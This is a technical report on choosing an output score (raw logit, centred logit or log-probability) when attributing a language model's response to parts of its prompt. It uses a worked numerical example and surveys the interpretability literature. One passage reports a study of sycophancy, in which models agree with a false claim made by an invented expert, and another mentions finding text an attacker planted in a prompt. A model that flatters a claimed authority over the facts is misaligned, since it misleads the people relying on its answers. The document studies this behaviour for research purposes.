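# Choosing the output score when attributing a language model's text to its prompt

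## How a language model writes text, and why attribution needs a single number

Input attribution methods divide the credit for a model's output among the parts of its input. For a language model, the input is a prompt, which may contain instructions, a question and pages of documents, and the output is text. A reader who finds an odd claim in a model's summary may want to know which sentence of the original, if any, led to it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses attribution scores to help verify a model's statements, to trim long documents to what a question needs, and to find text that an attacker planted to steer the answer. The paper distinguishes this kind of attribution, which looks for the text that caused a statement, from ordinary citation, which looks for text that supports it. When a model misreads a sentence in its source, for example, that sentence causes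 the resulting claim even though nothing in the document supports it.

An attribution method divides a single number, the output score, among the prompt parts, which can be tokens, sentences or whole documents. The output score is computed from the model's output. A language model produces a sequence of tokens, each from its own probability distribution, so whoever runs the attribution has to choose which number will represent this output.

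### One token at a time

Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of them, a language model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, its raw logit. A raw logit can be any real number and means little alone. The softmax function turns the whole list into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the raw logit of candidate token $v$, then

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

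where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Each probability therefore depends on every raw logit at that step. Taking logarithms gives $\ln p(v) = z_v - \ln \sum_u e^{z_u}$, and the subtracted term, which is the same for all candidates, is the normaliser. (Adding the same number to every raw logit raises the normaliser equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, a property with the name shift invariance.)

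A decoding rule then picks one token. It may draw at random according to the probabilities or always take the most likely token (*Looking beyond the next token*, 2025). The chosen token is added to the end of the input, and the model computes new logits for the next position. This process, called autoregressive generation, repeats until the response ends.

Strictly, such a model defines a probability only for one next token, as Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out. The probability of a whole response comes from the chain rule. For a prompt $x$ and a response of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

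$$p(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The product shrinks quickly with length. Even if every token has a probability of 0.99, a response of 200 tokens has a probability of only about 0.13.

Each factor in the product depends on the prompt and on the prefix, the response tokens that come before the current one. So every response token is the output of its own step and an input to all later steps. Nguyen (2026) says in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that "explaining the output" splits into several different questions because of this double role.

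The chain rule also lets a researcher score text without having the model generate anything. The researcher feeds the model the prompt and then the text, token by token, and records at each step the probability of the token that actually comes next. This is called teacher forcing. The term comes from training, where, as Bachmann and Nagarajan stress, the model receives the correct earlier tokens as its prefix, while in generation it receives its own earlier output. In attribution, the fixed text is called the target continuation, and it is usually the model's own response to the original prompt, or a span of that response. A researcher can alter the prompt, keep the target continuation unchanged, and see how probable it has become. The result doesn't depend on what the model would have written from the altered prompt, which might be entirely different.

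### The main attribution methods

Let $f$ be a function that takes a prompt and returns one real number. The standard attribution methods all measure how $f$ depends on the parts of the prompt.

Leave-one-out, the simplest method, deletes one part, recomputes $f$, and scores the part as the original value minus the new one. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied it to words in film reviews, using the log-likelihood that a sentiment classifier gave to the correct label as $f$. Some words had negative scores. For example, deleting "bonehead" from the positive phrase "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" raised the log-likelihood of the correct label.

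Gradient methods measure how fast $f$ changes when the input changes very slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) differentiates an image classifier's score for one class with respect to every pixel, which takes a single backward pass through the network. For text, the derivative is taken with respect to embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. The weakness of these methods is that a gradient depends only on how $f$ behaves very close to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for raising the output from 0 to 1.

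Integrated Gradients, the method they propose instead, adds up gradients along a straight path from a reference input $x'$ to the real input $x$. The share of input coordinate $i$ is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

and the shares sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property they call completeness. In practice the integral becomes a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path.

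The Shapley value comes from game theory. Start with no parts present, add them one at a time, credit each with the change in $f$ when it arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. With $N$ the set of all $n$ parts, this comes to

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that no other additive attribution satisfies three properties they consider desirable, including that the shares account for the whole output. The number of subsets doubles with each added part, so practical versions estimate the average from a sample of subsets.

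Fitting a linear surrogate also starts with removing parts of the input at random. We compute $f$ for each reduced input, then fit a linear function with one weight per part and use the weights as the attribution. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced this approach as LIME, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues adapted it to sentences in a prompt. Because usually only a few sentences matter to a given statement, they fit the surrogate in a way that pushes most weights to zero. In one of their examples, 32 randomly reduced inputs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

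These methods can give different attributions even for the same $f$. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the input that limits the result, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally. The researchers concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

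Any comparison also needs a reference prompt, an altered version of the original in which part of the text is "absent", and researchers build it in different ways. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the sentence. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, keep the position but average over every token that could have filled it, weighting each by its probability given the rest of the prompt.

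Choices of this kind have a large literature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) organises its survey around five of them, including the reference, the path from reference to input, and the treatment of absent features. The choice of $f$ is not one of the five. For a model with several classes, the notation section sets $f$ to the raw score of the target class, which is reasonable enough for a classifier.

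### Why one number, and why a response does not supply it

Attribution methods need a single number because they do arithmetic on the output. Leave-one-out subtracts one value of $f$ from another, the Shapley value averages such differences, and a surrogate fits a regression to values of $f$. Text such as "It is on Tuesday" can't be subtracted from "On Tuesday". Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when they extended LIME and Shapley-style methods to generated text in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, and they coined "scalarizer" for a function that turns the output into a real number. Other papers use "attribution target", "value function" or "step function" for what this report calls the output score.

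Gradient methods also need a single number to differentiate. A function with many outputs has a derivative, but it is a matrix that still has to be summarized. Computing the full matrix for one input token takes as many backward passes as the model's final internal vector has entries, which takes a lot of compute in a modern model. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) therefore picks a direction $v$, forms the weighted sum $v^{\mathsf T}y$ of the final vector $y$, and differentiates that sum in one pass. The choice of $v$ determines the output score, and so what the attribution measures.

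A classifier leaves little choice about what to attribute, because it assigns a label and explaining that label means explaining its score. Papers still differed in the form of the score they used. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw class score, Ribeiro and colleagues the probability, and Li and colleagues the log-likelihood, but all three are scores for the same single label.

Each step of text generation is a classification over the vocabulary, as Walker and Ewetz (2025) observe in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, so any method made for classifiers can explain a single generated token. But attributing a generated sequence yields a matrix, with an entry for each pair of input token and generated token, as Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) note in *Inseq*, which describes a software library that lets users choose the score. A prompt of 1,000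 tokens and a response of 200 produce 200,000 entries for the prompt alone, and a person who asked which sentence mattered still has no answer.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, those 200 steps produce 20 million raw logits, but attribution needs a single number. There are many ways to get one. One could average the raw logits of the tokens the model wrote, or add up their log-probabilities. One could compare the response with another response, or measure how far the entire distribution moved at each step. One could also let the model answer the altered prompt afresh and judge whether the new answer means the same thing. Each of these maps a prompt to a number and can be used with any of the methods above, except that gradient methods need a function they can differentiate.

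### The Tuesday example

A small case with invented numbers makes the differences between output scores easy to check by hand. The prompt has two removable sentences and a question:

- Sentence A: "The meeting is on Tuesday."
- Sentence B: "Answer in as few words as possible."
- Question: "When is the meeting?"

The model responds "On Tuesday", which counts here as two tokens. To keep the arithmetic short, the vocabulary has only three candidates at each step: "On", "It" and "Sorry" at step 1, and "Tuesday", "Monday" and "Friday" at step 2. With the full prompt, the logits at step 1 are 3, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which sum to 28.47, so "On" has a probability of 20.09 / 28.47 = 0.705. At step 2 the logits are 5, 2 and 1, and the same calculation gives "Tuesday" a probability of 148.41 / 158.52 = 0.936. By the chain rule, the probability of the whole response is 0.705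 × 0.936 = 0.660.

The other two rows of the table repeat the calculation with one sentence missing. The target continuation is still "On Tuesday", so step 2 always follows the prefix "On".

| Prompt | Raw logits, step 1 (On, It, Sorry) | p(On) | Raw logits, step 2 (Tuesday, Monday, Friday) | p(Tuesday) | p(On Tuesday) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3, 2, 0 | 0.705 | 5, 2, 1 | 0.936 | 0.660 |
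| Without A | 3, 3, 3 | 0.333 | 6, 6, 6 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| Without B | 1, 3, 0 | 0.114 | 5, 2, 1 | 0.936 | 0.107 |

Without sentence A, the prompt no longer mentions a day, and the three candidates tie at both steps. Without sentence B, the prompt no longer calls for a short answer, and "It", which would begin "It is on Tuesday", becomes the most likely candidate at step 1, with a probability of 0.844. Once "On" is in place, however, the probabilities at step 2 are the same as with the full prompt, because sentence A still gives the day.

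Leave-one-out needs only these three prompts, while the Shapley value would also need a fourth, with both sentences removed. Removing either sentence cuts the probability of the response to about a sixth of its original value, although A contains the fact needed to answer the question and B affects only the wording. We want to know how much A and B each mattered.

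## Raw logits and their average over a response

A cheap way to get one number out of a response is to take the raw logit of each token the model wrote and average over the response:

$$\bar z(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t(y_t)$$

Here $z_t(v)$ is the raw logit of candidate $v$ at step $t$, given the prompt $x$ and the prefix. In the Tuesday example, "On" has a raw logit of 3 and "Tuesday" has a raw logit of 5, so the score is their average, 4.0. For a single-token response, the score is that token's raw logit.

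In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) use this score to explain responses of up to 100 tokens from Google's Gemma 3. Their base method, AttnLRP, passes a number from the output back through the network, dividing it at each layer among that layer's inputs. They run it once for each response token, starting from that token's raw logit, and average the results over the response. They keep the shares of the prompt tokens and discard those of the prefix. For a prompt about a vegan recipe, the words "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" receive the largest shares.

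Other researchers use the raw logit of a single token. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) studied which part of a prompt leads a model to agree with a false claim by an invented expert. Their prompts end in "My answer is", so the answer is a single letter, and they apply Integrated Gradients to its raw logit. They then drop all negative attribution scores and compute the share of the remaining total that falls on the text about the expert. In 29 of 30 combinations of model and prompt layout, this share was higher when the model agreed with the expert than when it did not.

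A single study may use more than one score. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses the raw logit of the next word for its three gradient methods, but the probability of that word when it erases parts of the input. If gradients and erasure give different results in such a study, the difference could come from the method or from the score.

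### Averaging attributions and attributing the average

Baniecki and colleagues average attributions, while the formula above averages logits. For many methods the two come to the same thing. In the formula for the Shapley value, the output score $f$ appears only in the difference $f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)$, and the weights in front of that difference don't depend on $f$. Putting the average of several scores into the formula therefore gives the average of their Shapley values. The same holds for leave-one-out, which is a single difference, and for Integrated Gradients, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. AttnLRP behaves this way too, since its rules for dividing a number depend on the model's forward pass and not on which output the number came from. Writing $\phi_i$ for the share of part $i$,

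$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\phi_i(z_t) = \phi_i(\bar z)$$

as long as every step uses the same reference prompt and the same target continuation. In the Tuesday example, removing sentence A changes the raw logit of "On" from 3 to 3 and that of "Tuesday" from 5 to 6, so A scores 0 and -1 at the two steps, or -0.5 on average. Removing B takes "On" from 3 to 1 and leaves "Tuesday" at 5, which gives scores of 2 and 0 and an average of 1.0.

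With teacher forcing, one forward pass gives the logits at all steps. Because of this equality, one backward pass from their average then gives the gradient that would otherwise take a separate backward pass for each response token. The equality also lets someone who has stored the attributions for each token average them over any span of the response without running the model again.

If signs are discarded before averaging over the response tokens, the result is no longer an attribution of the average logit, and a completeness property like that of Integrated Gradients no longer applies to it. A gradient method, for example, returns a vector for each prompt token, with one entry per embedding coordinate. A common way to turn this vector into one number is to take its length, which is never negative. Suppose a sentence in the prompt raises the logit of one response token by 2 and lowers that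 of another by 2. Its signed scores average to 0, but their absolute values average to 2. Nguyen and colleagues keep only positive scores. Setting negative scores to zero before averaging gives 1 in this example, while doing so afterwards gives 0. The order makes no difference for their one-token answers, but it would for a longer response.

### Each step has a free shift

The main objection to raw logits is that shift invariance allows the number added to all the logits at a step to differ for every input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show why this matters for image classifiers. Adding any function $g(x)$ of the image to every logit $f_i(x)$ leaves the classifier's predictions, its training loss and the gradients of that loss unchanged. But the gradient of each logit becomes $\nabla f_i(x) + \nabla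 g(x)$, which can be anything because $g$ can be anything. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

In a language model, the shift can differ at each generation step. Let $g_t(x)$ be the number added to all the logits at step $t$ for prompt $x$. The averaged logit then changes by the average of the $g_t(x)$, and the leave-one-out score of part $i$ changes by the average of $g_t(x) - g_t(x_{\setminus i})$, where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without that part. A suitable choice of shifts can therefore give any prompt part any score. The logits in the average also have no common zero, so a raw logit of 6 at one step can't be meaningfully compared with a 5 at another. Even at the same step, removing A raises the logit of "Tuesday" from 5 to 6 while its probability falls from 0.936 to 0.333.

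Averaging raw logits can give badly wrong scores, as in the Tuesday example. Removing A, the sentence with the answer, raises the averaged logit from 4.0 to 4.5, so A scores -0.5, as if it had counted against the response, while B scores +1.0.

A second model is the same as the first, except that it adds 3 to every step-2 logit whenever A is in the prompt. With the full prompt, its logits at step 2 are 8, 5 and 4 instead of 5, 2 and 1, and "Tuesday" still has a probability of 0.936. The averaged logit is now 5.5 with the full prompt and 4.5 without A, so A scores +1.0. B still scores +1.0, because A is present whether or not B is removed. The two models give the same probabilities for every prompt, so their text is indistinguishable, but A's score shows it opposing the answer in the first model and supporting it as strongly as B in the second.

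Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built a real network of this kind. They took VGG19, a standard image classifier, summed the activations at the upper left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to the logits of all classes, which left the output probabilities unchanged. They then used Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap from the gradients at a late layer, to find a soccer ball in one picture and a dog in another. They also applied it to the soccer ball picture for the class "maze", for which the original network's heatmap follows the lines on the grass. Heatmaps based on the logits moved to the upper left corner in every case, while those based on the probabilities stayed in place. This is a proof of concept on a couple of images, and the change to the network was deliberate. But they also show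 that further training would not remove the change, because the loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so its derivative with respect to the added term is zero.

### The averaged logit also explains the normaliser

Since a raw logit is the sum of a log-probability and the normaliser at its step, the averaged logit splits into two averages:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t z_t(y_t) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \ln p_t(y_t) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t N_t$$

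where $p_t(y_t)$ is the probability of the response token at step $t$ and $N_t$ is the normaliser. For any of the linear methods above, the attribution splits in the same way. The first part tells us how a sentence changed the probability of the response. The second tells us how it changed the normaliser, which does not affect the text under any of the usual decoding rules. Taking the most likely token ignores it, as does sampling, and as does sampling at a different temperature, which divides all the logits by the same number before the softmax.

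The leave-one-out scores from the Tuesday example split as follows:

| Sentence | Score from average log-probability | Score from average normaliser | Score from averaged logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 | -1.39 | -0.50 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

The two sentences matter almost equally when scored by average log-probability. The normaliser accounts for the whole gap between them in the last column and for the minus sign on A. In the second model, with its extra 3, A's normaliser value would be +0.11 and its log-probability value would still be 0.89.

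### The case for raw logits

One reply from researchers who use raw logits is that nobody adds 3 to the logits of a deployed model, and a trained model's shift is as much a fact about it as anything else. Srinivas and Fleuret take this seriously because logit gradients in ordinary classifiers tend to pick out sensible parts of the image, which would be odd if the shift were random. However, the training loss doesn't determine the shift. Lerma and Lucas (2023) argue in a companion paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, that two training runs could produce models with the same outputs and very different logit gradients, though they don't present two such runs.

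In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) applied AttnLRP to GPT-2 small, an old language model whose raw logit for the predicted token is around -100. The shares AttnLRP assigns sum to the logit it starts from, so here it was mostly dividing up the offset. The researchers then blanked out the tokens of 300 sentences one by one, once from most to least relevant and once in the opposite order, and recorded the probability of the predicted token. With a good attribution, that probability should fall faster in the first order. It did so for only 6% of the sentences, whereas a random ranking would give about half, so the heatmap was inverted. With a corrected logit, described below, the figure was 99%.

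So the shift in a real trained model's logits can ruin an attribution, but how much it matters depends on the method. A constant offset of -100 cancels in leave-one-out, which subtracts one logit from another, and in Integrated Gradients, whose shares sum to the difference between two logits. The shift distorts these methods' results only when it varies with the prompt, as in the Tuesday example. How often that changes the ranking of prompt parts in practice has to be measured, as discussed below with log-odds.

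The most practical argument for logits is that they don't saturate. The derivative of a probability $p$ with respect to the token's own logit is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.06 for "Tuesday", at 0.936, and would be 0.001 at 0.999, so a gradient method that starts from the probability has almost no signal when the probability is close to 1. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) attributes logits for this reason, and also because errors in approximating the final softmax would spread through the whole network. For image classifiers, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that attributions can locate the relevant region better when they explain logits, although the difference from probabilities shrinks as the number of classes grows. The benchmark explains logits with plain gradients and methods like Integrated Gradients, but explains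 probabilities with methods related to Grad-CAM, which rely on probabilities to build accurate heatmaps.

Saturation is a problem for probabilities under gradient methods, and raw logits are not the only solution. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value don't use gradients, so they register the fall from 0.936 to 0.333. Path methods such as Integrated Gradients include gradients from regions where the model is less certain. Lerma and Lucas therefore recommend logits only for methods prone to vanishing gradients, and probabilities for path methods. They add that Integrated Gradients on logits can give different results for two networks that behave identically, which the method was designed to prevent. Plain gradients can be applied to the log-odds, which neither saturate nor depend on the shift. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which studies how to trace outputs back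 to training documents, shows that gradients of the log-probability shrink by the factor $1-p$ for confident tokens, while gradients of the log-odds do not.

Raw logits are also easy to decompose. In a transformer, a token's raw logit is a linear function of the model's last hidden state (in GPT-2, after a rescaling that analysts often treat as constant), and that state is a sum of contributions from the model's components, so each component contributes a definite amount to the logit. This is very useful for studying a model's internals but less useful for attributing text to a prompt, because the last hidden state is not a sum of contributions from the prompt's sentences. The difference between two logits, or between a logit and the average of all of them, is also linear in the hidden state, a fact that Chen and colleagues rely on.

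The most interesting defence comes from Srinivas and Fleuret, who read $e^{f_i(x)}$ as the unnormalised joint density of image $x$ and label $i$. This reading is always available, because dividing by the sum over all labels gives back the softmax. The log of this sum is, up to a constant, the log-density of the image itself. Attributing a raw logit therefore covers both what makes the input likely and what makes the label likely given the input.

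To test whether this hidden density explains why logit gradients look sensible, they trained classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with an extra term that pulls the density towards that of the real images. The logit gradients became more structured and more explanatory, and pushing the density away from the data had the opposite effect. The extra term lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. This result helps explain why the heatmaps look sensible, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the model chose a label, because the heatmap partly shows what a typical image looks like. They recommend against using logits for deletion tests for the same reason.

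Algebraically, the same interpretation applies to text. Sentence A's normaliser score of -1.39 would mean that the prompt is more typical without A under the implicit density. But ordinary next-token training gives no reason to trust that density, since the loss doesn't change when the same amount is added to every logit. A reader who asks which sentence led to "On Tuesday" also isn't asking how typical the prompt is.

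### What one logit leaves out

A raw logit has another weakness, which would remain even if training did fix the shift. It misses cases where a prompt part makes a token more likely by lowering the logits of its rivals. At step 1 of the Tuesday example, "On" has a logit of 3 with or without sentence A, but A lowers "It" from 3 to 2 and "Sorry" from 3 to 0, which raises the probability of "On" from 0.333 to 0.705. The raw logit gives A a score of zero for this. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* acknowledges a related gap in its method. Because the method stops at the logit, it misses suppressive mechanisms, such as a group of attention heads in GPT-2 that suppress the name the model is about to write.

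For images, Walter, Vreeken and Fischer say in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025, revised 2026) that using logits is a main cause of heatmaps that highlight important and irrelevant features alike. They propose computing a heatmap for each of several classes and comparing them. In the first version of the paper, *Now you see me!* (2025), a softmax over the classes' attributions at each pixel measures how strongly the pixel supports one class relative to the others, and the final heatmap keeps only pixels whose score for that class is above chance.

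One test puts four images in a two-by-two grid and measures how much of the heatmap for a class lands on the right image. For Grad-CAM on the classifier ResNet-50, the share rose from 0.72 to 0.91, and for guided backpropagation it rose from 0.35 to 0.89. The gains on a vision transformer were about half as large on average. The revised paper reports improvements of up to a factor of two across 18 attribution methods and 7 architectures.

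I don't think these numbers show how much using logits hurts results in general, because the method in the grid test compares exactly the four classes that appear in the picture, which gives it a strong hint.

The same version also reports how quickly the classifier's confidence recovers as pixels return in order of importance. On this measure, comparing classes barely helped Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 (0.73 to 0.74) and slightly hurt it on the vision transformer (0.54 to 0.51).

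### Centred logits

The simplest fix is to subtract the average of all the raw logits at that step from each one. A shift that adds the same amount to every logit also adds it to the average, so it cancels. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which introduced the attribution method DeepLIFT, made the same correction through the weights of a classifier's last layer, so a unit that feeds all classes equally scores zero. Chen and colleagues do this for GPT-2's whole vocabulary, and this correction took AttnLRP from 6% to 99%. Where a task has an obvious wrong answer, they subtract that answer's logit instead, which also cancels the shift.

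In the Tuesday example, the average logit with the full prompt is 1.67 at step 1 and 2.67 at step 2. The centred logits of "On" and "Tuesday" are therefore 1.33 and 2.33, and their average is 1.83. Without A, all candidates tie, so both centred logits are 0. Without B, they are -0.33 and 2.33, and their average is 1.00. A now scores 1.83 and B scores 0.83. The sentence with the answer has a positive score, and adding 3 to all the logits at step 2 does not change either score.

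Oh and Noh, in *Beyond Softmax* (2025), go further and replace the softmax by training a second output layer for an image classifier, with a separate yes-or-no output for each class. In this layer a logit of zero always means a probability of one half, so adding the same constant to every logit now changes the probabilities. To test the heatmaps, they kept only the highlighted parts of each image and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. On a set of bird photographs, with ResNet-50 and a basic heatmap method, the average fall shrank from 44% to 14%, though for one other pairing of network and dataset it grew from 31% to 44%. The drawback is that the heatmap now explains the new layer, while the old one still makes the predictions.

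Centring keeps the original model, but it is also somewhat arbitrary. A centred logit is the average of $\ln(p(y_t)/p(v))$ over all candidates $v$, so it compares the chosen token with every other token in the vocabulary and weights each comparison equally, even though the model would practically never write most of those tokens at a given step. The centred score therefore only roughly measures how much a component raises the token's probability, which is what Chen and colleagues say it measures.

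Suppose that, without B, the logit of "Sorry" at step 1 were -6 instead of 0. "Sorry" was already unlikely there, so the probability of "On" rises only from 0.114 to 0.119. But the average logit at that step falls from 1.33 to -0.67, which raises the centred logit of "On" from -0.33 to 1.67 and lowers B's score from +0.83 to -0.17. The negative score implies that B works against the response, even though B still makes "On" about six times as likely. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, no single token changes the average this much, but thousands of unlikely tokens can if their logits shift together.

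The log-probability avoids this because it subtracts the normaliser instead of the plain average, and a candidate affects the normaliser in proportion to its probability. With the log-probability, the same change to "Sorry" moves B's score only from 0.91 to 0.89.

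## The log-probability of a fixed continuation

A token's log-probability is its raw logit minus the normaliser. Adding up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response gives a score for the whole text:

$$F(x;y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

By the chain rule, the sum of the response tokens' log-probabilities, each conditioned on the prompt $x$ and the preceding response tokens, is the log-probability that the model writes exactly the response $y$ when given $x$. With teacher forcing, a single forward pass gives all the terms. *Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026) calculates log-probabilities this way to measure how much a suspected source helps a model predict a passage that may be plagiarised. Its code first subtracts the largest raw logit at each position from all the logits there, which keeps the exponentials from overflowing. This doesn't change the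 log-probabilities, because softmax is unaffected by subtracting the same number from every logit.

The score is zero for a response the model is certain to write and negative for any other. With the full prompt, the score for "On Tuesday" is -0.415, the sum of -0.349 for "On" and -0.066 for "Tuesday".

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) used this score to test whether a model's explanation draws on the same words of the question as its answer. They attributed more than 85,000 multiple-choice answers, and 428,000 explanations of those answers, to the words of the questions.

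### What a difference in log-probability means

Attribution methods work with differences between values of the score. For the original prompt $x$ and a reference prompt $x'$,

$$F(x;y)-F(x';y)=\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x')}$$

This score is a log-likelihood ratio, measured in nats. A prompt part that scores $s$ nats makes this exact response $e^s$ times as probable as it would be under the reference prompt. A score of 0.69 means the part doubles the probability, and a score of 2.30 means a tenfold increase. A negative score means the response would be more probable without the part.

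Because the score is a sum over response tokens, each difference also splits by token. In the Tuesday example, with leave-one-out, this gives:

| Sentence removed | Nats from "On" | Nats from "Tuesday" | Total | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the meeting is on Tuesday) | 0.75 | 1.03 | 1.78 | 5.9 |
| B (answer in few words) | 1.82 | 0.00 | 1.82 | 6.2 |

The instruction about brevity scores slightly higher than the fact. This is correct because the score measures what made the exact wording probable. Without B, the model would most likely open with "It". "It is on Tuesday" would tell a reader the same fact, but the score counts it as a failure to write "On Tuesday". Someone who wants to know where the day came from could score only the token "Tuesday", for which A gets 1.03 nats and B gets nothing, or use a score that treats paraphrases as equal.

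The table also shows that A gets 0.75 nats for "On", a word with no information about the day. Without A, the model has no day to report, so it is as likely to open with "Sorry" as with "On". A got no credit for this under the raw logit.

A gap of 0.04 nats between A and B is a factor of only 1.04 in probability, which is weak evidence about which sentence mattered more. Shilpika and colleagues point out that identical runs on a graphics processor can give slightly different log-probabilities, because parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order. They used slower, deterministic settings to avoid this.

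Adding differences in log-probability, measured in nats, is equivalent to multiplying probability ratios. If a method's shares sum to the total difference, as Shapley values do, the corresponding ratios multiply to the total ratio. Leave-one-out scores need not sum to the total difference. The scores for sentences A and B sum to 3.60 nats, but removing both sentences could lower the log-probability by more or less than that.

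### The gradient compares a token with its rivals

Gradient methods differentiate the score with respect to the input. For a single token $y$, with $z_v$ the raw logit of candidate $v$,

$$\nabla \ln p(y)=\nabla z_y-\sum_v p(v)\,\nabla z_v=\sum_v p(v)\,\nabla (z_y-z_v)$$

The left-hand equality comes from differentiating the normaliser, which gives the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. The right-hand equality holds because the probabilities sum to 1. The gradient is therefore a weighted average of contrasts between the chosen token and every token in the vocabulary. Each contrast is a difference between two logits at the same step, so a number added to all the logits at that step cancels, even if it varies with the prompt.

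The weights also solve the problem with centred logits, which compare the chosen token equally with every candidate, however unlikely. At step 1 of the Tuesday example, the contrast between "On" and "It" has a weight of 0.26, while the contrast between "On" and "Sorry" has a weight of 0.035. The contrast of "On" with itself is zero, so only the other weights matter. They add up to $1-p(y)$, the factor that shrinks the gradient for confident tokens.

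For image classifiers, there is direct evidence that such contrasts give better explanations than a single logit. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated experiments by Wang and Wang (2022), who had explained a class by taking its logit attribution and subtracting those of the other classes, weighted by their relative probabilities. For plain gradients, this weighted contrast has the same direction as the gradient of the log-probability. Eriksson and colleagues shifted image pixels slightly along different gradients and measured the effect on nine networks. Shifts along the weighted contrast raised the probability of the class and the networks' accuracy. Shifts along the gradient of the raw logit, or along that gradient minus a plain average over the classes, raised the logit instead.

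They also tested heatmaps from Grad-CAM on a classifier of bird species, using images where the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They kept the regions that counted in favour of this species and blurred everything else. The species' share of the top two species' combined probability rose from 0.29 to 0.46 with heatmaps from the logit, and to 0.76 with heatmaps from the weighted contrast.

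For text, Nguyen measured how much the ranking of prompt tokens differs between the raw logit and the log-probability. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to answers of up to 16 tokens that OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, gave to 120 factual questions. The two rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.57 (1 would mean the same order) and shared 60% of their top five tokens. Part of the disagreement may come from numerical error. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and abrupt changes in that selection along the integration path make Integrated Gradients unreliable on this model.

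### Length

Some researchers divide the sum by the number of response tokens. For a fixed response, this doesn't change the ranking, because the number of tokens is the same for every altered prompt. A's score falls from 1.78 to 0.89 and B's from 1.82 to 0.91, so B still scores higher.

Length starts to matter when comparing different responses. Suppose a sentence in the prompt adds 0.05 nats to the log-probability of each of 200 response tokens. The sum is 10 nats, so the sentence makes the whole response about 22,000 times as probable. The average is 0.05 nats, an increase of about 5% in the probability of a typical token. Both are correct, but a rule such as "report every sentence that scores above 1 nat" would flag almost every sentence for long responses if it used the sum, and could miss a sentence that determined a single crucial word if it used the average.

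Some comparisons avoid the problem. Admoni and colleagues compare the attribution of an answer with that of an explanation, which can be up to 400 tokens long. They use cosine similarity and rank correlation, which don't change when all the scores for one response are divided by the same number, so the sum works as well as the average.

Length also matters for penalised fits. A linear surrogate like that of Cohen-Wang and colleagues has few non-zero weights because the fit adds a penalty to the squared error, equal to $\lambda$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Dividing the output score by the response length $T$ shrinks the weights but not $\lambda$, which is equivalent to keeping the undivided score and using a penalty of $\lambda T$. In the simplest case, where the parts vary independently, the penalty reduces the size of each weight by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If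 that amount is 1, a weight of 1.78 shrinks to 0.78. If the score is first divided by 2, the weight is 0.89 and the penalty reduces it to zero. For a response of 200 tokens, the penalty is in effect 200 times as strong, so anyone who switches from the sum to the average has to choose $\lambda$ again.

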